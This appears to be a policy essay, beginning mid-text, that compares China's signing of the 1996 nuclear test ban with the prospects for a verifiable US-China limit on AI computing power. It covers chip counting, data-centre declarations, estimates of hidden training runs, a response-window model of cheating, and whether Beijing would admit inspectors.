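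China partly gave way on what evidence countries could use to request an inspection. The treaty lets them submit technical information from their own systems if they gathered it in line with international law, but it does not provide for the use of spies' reports. In return, China made inspections harder to approve. An earlier draft required a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, and the two sides settled on 30.

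Beijing accepted in principle that foreigners could inspect its test site on short notice. It has never had to let them in under the treaty, because inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force. But China takes part in the monitoring network, and Sha counts 12 of the network's stations there.

### Three explanations for the signature

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, gives the best-known explanation in his 2008 book *Social States*. He argues that the treaty limited China more than it limited China's stronger rivals, and that nobody offered a reward or threatened a punishment large enough to explain why China signed. In his view, Chinese leaders signed because they cared about their country's image as a responsible major power and didn't want to be isolated as opponents of a popular treaty.

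Participants' accounts support him. Zou writes that China announced its moratorium partly to show that it was adapting to a world trend towards cooperation. Sha describes a related argument within the government in 1995, after Beijing decided at the last minute to support extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for only 25 years. He says he got the decision reversed by pointing out that many developing countries wanted a permanent extension and that opposing them would be "politically wrong". His account concerns a different treaty, dates from two decades later and gives him the leading role, but it suggests that such arguments could influence decisions in Beijing.

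China also faced some material pressure. Sha recalled in China Daily (2014) that Washington had put great pressure on China to stop testing. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article in The Japan Times, notes that some commentators credited Japan's partial suspension of aid. Japan froze most of its grants in 1995 but continued its much larger loans, and China tested twice more the following year. This pressure seems too weak to have decided the matter.

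A second explanation is that China had collected enough test data by July 1996. The timing fits well, since the 1993 promise gave China's scientists almost three years to finish their work. Most Western analysts think they used the time to develop smaller warheads for mobile missiles. If reputation had been the main concern throughout, China probably would not have tested three days after a conference called for a ban. Zou adds that China already had "an effective nuclear force for self-defense" and would maintain its weapons without further tests.

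China also needed less from its tests than a country trying to match the American arsenal. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear strategy, describes a modest force built on the idea that even a small chance of retaliation deters an attack. The Japan Times article also suggests that China expected a technical breakthrough to replace testing, though this is an admitted assumption. Having enough data to stop testing does not explain why China would sign a permanent ban, since it could have stopped quietly and kept the option of starting again.

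The third explanation is that the other nuclear powers were bound too. Sha describes a bargain in which the five powers stopped testing and other countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. China's insistence on including India, a neighbour with which it had fought a war, shows that it cared who else would be restricted. But China did not resume announced testing after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, or after the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. American and Russian restraint may therefore have mattered more to China than a complete set of legal commitments.

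The test data best explains when China stopped testing, and reputation best explains why it signed the ban. Reciprocity was probably necessary for both, since it is hard to imagine China giving up testing while the United States continued.

### The American charge of a secret test

In February 2026 the United States accused China of breaking the ban. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 that was almost certainly an explosion. He claimed China had hidden it by detonating the device in a large underground chamber, which muffles the shock. American officials put the explosion at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

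China called the US allegation of a secret nuclear test groundless and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Independent specialists have neither confirmed the allegation nor ruled it out. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, said the signal resembled an explosion but was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network detected two tiny events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause from that data alone. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly fifty times the alleged size.

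Inspectors might have settled the question by visiting Lop Nur soon after the event, but the treaty's inspection rules were not in force. The strict conditions that China demanded for entry into force have therefore left it unable to use an inspection to clear its name.

The two governments may be looking for a substitute. In October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cited a source who said Chinese officials had first raised the idea of visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed this. Meanwhile, the United States set off 16 tons of conventional explosive underground in Nevada to practise detecting a muffled nuclear test.

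If the charge is true, China has cheated, and its signature is less reliable than it appears. But a 10-ton explosion would be tiny compared with the tests China gave up, most of which were in the thousands of tons or more, and the ban would still have halted its regular testing programme for 30 years.

### What China's arms-control record shows

The test ban is hard to reconcile with the common claim that China refuses serious arms control. McGuire, who thinks Beijing would break an AI agreement, says China has long refused substantive measures with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think the Soviet Union's concessions helped cause its decline. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes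 similar judgements by American officials from both parties, then questions them.

McGuire's claim is strongest for direct deals with Washington. China has accepted much more in treaties that bind many countries. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit its chemical plants, including commercial ones. Its suspicion of arms control evidently hasn't stopped it from joining agreements, though it may prefer ones that don't look like concessions to the United States.

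China has consistently refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons. The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired in February 2026. CNN puts the American stockpile at about 5,000 warheads and China's at about 600. In *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, Feng cites a US Defense Department estimate that China's total will probably exceed 1,000 by the end of the decade. When Trump suggested three-way talks in September 2026, Xi pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals.

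That refusal is consistent with China's acceptance of the test ban in 1996. Sha remembers telling the president of the 1995 conference that the superpowers should disarm first and that China, France and Britain would follow. The superpowers had already stopped testing by 1996, but they still have thousands more warheads than China.

But China hasn't shown much interest in an equal ceiling either. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers would probably leave room for everything China is building. China has not volunteered to observe it. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a small force is safer if an enemy doesn't know where it is, and checking a limit would reveal the force's size and location. American negotiators may therefore be wrong to expect China to welcome an AI ceiling because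 it leaves room to grow.

Beijing's position has shifted slightly since then. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to discuss nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. However, he did not accept any limit either. Feng regards such talks as a way for Beijing to win concessions by threatening to walk out, and China did suspend its last nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan.

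### What carries over to AI

Judged by the four questions, the test ban is a stronger example of restraint than any of the AI cases. China's leaders had years to consider it, and they finished their tests first, which made the ban bearable. Their restraint then lasted for decades, unless the American charge that China has tested since is true. The question about blame doesn't apply, because no accident prompted the decision.

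The most useful lesson for an AI agreement is that the stronger powers stopped testing first, and China signed after using the interval to improve its position. American laboratories would find it much harder to wait almost four years. If AI models double in capability every four months, as McGuire says, they would double more than 11 times in that period. A wait of a few months is more realistic, but China would have to believe that it could reach an acceptable level in that time.

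China's leadership may not believe that any level of AI capability is enough. A country can deter an attack with a few hundred warheads even if its enemy has thousands, but a company with the second-best model still loses customers to the company with the best one. No Chinese industry lost sales when nuclear tests ended, whereas a cap on AI training would affect companies across a large commercial industry.

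Cheating would also be easier. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the monitoring network can detect it without China's cooperation. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. The argument over the 2020 event shows how long suspicion can last even when there is a physical signal to study.

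Concern for its reputation would probably also influence China less than it did in 1996. In the 1990s developing countries wanted a test ban, and they could press for one because the nuclear powers needed their votes to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of those countries now want cheap access to AI, which China's open models give them. They might see a training cap as another attempt by rich countries to keep a technology for themselves, and China could win more goodwill by opposing it than by signing. That could change if an AI accident harmed several developing countries and their governments began demanding limits.

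## Limits on computing power that both sides could verify

China and the United States would each want proof that the other was keeping to a mutual limit, but seismic stations can't detect a training run as they can a nuclear test. Most proposals for checking a limit therefore focus on compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several technical reasons, including that training frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips also fill large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms.

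To verify a limit on computing power, inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips each country has, where they are and what they are running. Inspectors could start counting and locating chips today, but it is still hard to establish what the chips are running without seeing almost everything a company does.

### From the chip factory to the training run

A count of high-end AI chips would start at the few factories that make nearly all of them. Each factory would report every chip it made and who bought it, and data centres would report what arrived, so a diverted batch would show up as a difference between the two lists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments could track new production much more easily than chips already sold. To trace those, investigators would have to go through the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC.

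The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised in July, recommends that the two countries agree to a "verified slowdown". The plan estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find because they leave few formal records. Nvidia's records don't cover the chips Huawei designs, so a count would also have to include Chinese factories. No such international count exists yet.

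Chips could also reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far they are from each server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say this probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

Each government would then declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. The declaration would not itself reveal hidden sites, but it would make any undeclared large site a violation, whatever its purpose. About 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A. Military sites are the most likely to be left out. Barnett warns that states may keep many AI chips in sensitive military sites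 and refuse to declare them. Neither country currently has to make such a declaration to the other.

Each side could compare the other's list with satellite images and electricity use. Both can already do this without the other's permission, and it should reveal very large undeclared sites. Smaller sites are harder to spot. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, but 10,000 draw only 14, so a site that size could pass for an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking the chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

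Inspectors would also visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart wrote that inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. The visits would reveal a false count at those sites, but not what happened in buildings the inspectors couldn't enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by allowing short-notice inspections of any facility, which the inspected country can't refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no country has ever requested such an inspection.

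The hardest step is confirming what the chips are running. An agreement might allow a data centre to serve customers with existing models but not to train a larger one. The data centre could log its computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the results. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger updates that chips must share during a big training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

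Engineers are now testing some of these ideas. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that recomputes declared work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Both companies have an interest in promoting the technology, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Barnett notes that governments without trusted monitoring could let inspectors see every job in full or, as a last resort, switch the chips off. Switching them off would be easy to check but would end the income from existing models.

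### How long a hidden run would take

Suppose a government kept some chips off its declaration and used them for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but in practice achieves 40% of that. The time needed is:

operations ÷ (number of chips × speed × share of speed achieved)

The training run would take about four years with 10,000 chips and about 145 days with 100,000. A cheating government would need roughly 40,000 hidden chips to finish it within a year.

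Better algorithms shorten the run because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long it would take to match the original model after such progress.

| Algorithmic progress since the deal began | Compute needed | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
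| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 4 years | 145 days |
| One year at 3 times a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 482 days | 48 days |
| Two years at 3 times a year | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 161 days | 16 days |
| One year at 60 times a year | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 24 days | 2 days |

More chips would shorten the run further. If the hidden stock doubled every six months, 10,000 chips would become 40,000 after a year. Combined with the slower rate of algorithmic progress, that would cut the run from four years to about 120 days. A good chip count should prevent most of this growth, because new chips would go to declared sites. It would do much less to slow algorithmic progress, because researchers can improve algorithms on small machines.

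The missing chips could matter even if the count were very good. Plan A estimates that the count would miss 1.5% of chips, which would be 300,000 if the world had 20 million chips of this speed. These would probably be scattered among many owners and countries, but a government that had stockpiled a large share of them before the deal could use them.

Cheating would take longer in practice than the arithmetic implies. The developers would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, and Barnett thinks recruiting leading researchers into a secret programme could attract attention. Spreading a training run across many small sites is also difficult. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

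Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a compute limit set below the size of current training runs wouldn't pause development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. A fixed limit would therefore weaken every year, and the two governments would have to lower it regularly or restrict research as well.

### "Agreements Have a Clock"

In a November 2026 working paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a government would have to respond if its rival cheated during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls this the response window, the time a country has to act on a secret advance. For a leading country whose rival secretly resumes development, the formula is:

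response window = rival's catch-up time − time needed to restart

If a rival that cheats needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the leader has ten months to discover the cheating and decide to act.

A follower usually needs longer than its lag to catch up, because it makes some of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ, where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a rival that has stopped.

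The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

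Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country caught cheating falls back to the open race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors must have that 32% chance of catching a cheater within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

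| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the window falls below 6.9 months. These figures assume the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes two months, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9.

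The paper opens with Plan A, in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan doesn't calculate how long that pause could hold. The paper's main example is a 36-month pause. The closest case to Plan A is a 72-month pause in a version of the model where AI advances more slowly, and that agreement can hold until month 19.1. If Plan A's pause began in January 2035 and followed either example, it would become too expensive to police around the summer of 2036, more than three years before the planned restart. The comparison is rough because the countries in Gan's model pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's pause comes later, when AI matches top human experts.

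The exact month deserves little weight because Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind the payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats throughout the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after restarting. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to fear this kind of cheating. But few security officials would accept a system that probably misses a secret programme, even if a 32% chance of catching a cheat may be enough to deter one in the model.

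The direction of the result is more convincing. A limit inspectors can police in its first year becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement in Gan's example to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, verified by inspectors, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

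China's progress would make an agreement harder to reach. In the model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is then possible at the original monitoring cost. Beijing might find a mutual limit more acceptable as it approached equality, but both governments would have less time to respond to cheating.

An agreement also needs a rule for open withdrawal. Finke, who assumes an American lead of about seven months, recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long.

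### Inspecting laboratories, chips and research

Choussat and Khoja think the two countries could verify a slowdown without new technology. They propose putting foreign inspectors inside each leading company. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and look at everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records, and the inspectors could use AI agents to search them.

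This would allow more precise limits than a cap on compute. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could stop a company from letting AI systems do AI research on their own, or restrict post-training, the stage that improves a model after its main training run. Inspectors who could see only chip use might struggle to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one. For projects outside the known companies, though, the plan relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, so it has the same blind spots as the steps above.

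MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cover far more of the economy. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is one five-hundredth of the compute in the hidden run calculated above. It is also below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the draft's estimate, so China's developers could not repeat a run they completed before the end of January 2025.

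Because 10,000 chips could pass the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, the draft has to control small clusters. It bans clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% use, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to deal with universities and small companies as well as the few firms at the frontier. The authors acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information.

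They also want to restrict research, and Scher's paper lists 28 ways to help enforce those restrictions, including interviews, resident auditors and AI systems that review code. Monitoring chips would often be useless for policing research, because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

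However, some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test their ideas. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI. Inspectors could therefore focus on people and organisations with the right skills, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

Whole-lab inspection suits a short limit best, such as a one-year ceiling, because it needs no new technology and a few companies do most frontier work. It would still need a chip count accurate enough to rule out a secret stock of tens of thousands of chips. A halt lasting decades would need something closer to the MIRI treaty and its research controls, since algorithms would have much longer to improve. Scher, Barnett and the people who wrote the draft all work at MIRI, which wants such a halt, so they have thought hard about enforcing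 one but may underestimate how much Beijing and Washington would refuse to accept.

### Would Beijing let inspectors in?

Beijing has already objected to tracking features in chips, one of the least intrusive verification methods. In July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to include tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

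That objection concerned tracking that would help the United States enforce its own export controls. A system that both countries designed and applied equally would be less one-sided. Chinese officials could still fear that a feature meant to locate a chip might one day disable it or reveal a military site. They could ask for Chinese-made devices, but Washington would distrust the readings. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace such technology, so to refuse tracking features, Beijing would have to accept more foreign inspectors.

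China already admits foreign inspectors to its chemical plants and some civil nuclear sites, but inspectors in an AI company would see much more of what Beijing wants to hide. Counting chips would reveal China's total computing power, including any smuggled Nvidia chips, and access to company messages might reveal work for the military or security services. The narrower checks that Amodo describes, which would confirm specific claims without revealing model weights or customer data, should be easier for Beijing to accept, but they are the least developed.

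China's political system also makes verification harder. A regulator that answers to the Party can enforce an order from Xi, but it can't credibly assure Washington that Xi is keeping his word. If the leadership decided to cheat, the Cyberspace Administration would be expected to help. Whistleblowers are one of Scher's main ways of finding secret projects, but in China they could be charged with espionage for telling foreign inspectors about a state programme.

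Local officials might cheat even when Beijing wanted to comply. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013–17, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their industries, and changed this practice only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A city that depended on an AI company for growth might hide chips in the same way, so China's leaders could find foreign inspections useful, as long as they controlled what the inspectors could access.

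Chinese leaders' strongest reason to accept inspections is that Chinese inspectors would enter American laboratories in return. The inspectors could check that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped and find out how capable their unreleased models were. This would address a suspicion that American promises cannot remove. Because China is behind, what the inspectors learned about training models might also be more useful to it than the secrets its own companies gave up.

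The United States would see the same benefit as a drawback. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. Halving the follower's learning rate lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so inspections that taught Chinese developers more would presumably shorten it. The United States would then have less time to respond to cheating, although the inspections would make cheating easier to detect. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can already steal most of these secrets, but this is more plausible for methods that staff discuss widely than for the details of a whole training system.

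Beijing would probably accept declarations, which it can control, and satellite monitoring, which it can't prevent, most readily. It might allow visits to commercial data centres if American sites were equally open. Unrestricted access to companies and military sites looks very unlikely unless China's leaders already feared an unchecked race more than they feared exposure.

### Verification without a wish for limits

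Verification could make a deal possible by removing one good reason to reject it. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow down would still refuse if American laboratories could continue in secret, and an American president would have the same worry about China. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the rules the two countries negotiate will depend largely on whether those rules can be verified. Scher and Thiergart suggest that effective verification could even be "a catalyst for international agreements", as it has been before.

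Verification can't make either government want to slow down, though. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Perfect monitoring would even strengthen Beijing's main objection to a freeze, because it would guarantee that China stayed in second place.

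Supporters of verification mostly assume that governments will want limits, without explaining why they would. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and Finke assumes that governments see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. MIRI's draft treaty states that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Plan A puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, even though it considers verification feasible.

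Governments could want a limit before the equipment to verify it is ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research, although engineers could probably design and test one device for monitoring existing chips in less than two years. A government frightened by an accident might stay willing to accept a limit for only a few months. IFP, an American think tank, therefore recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. The two sides could begin with a single data centre in each country and agree on how to count its chips. Neither would have to slow any training, and each would learn whether the other was willing to allow access.
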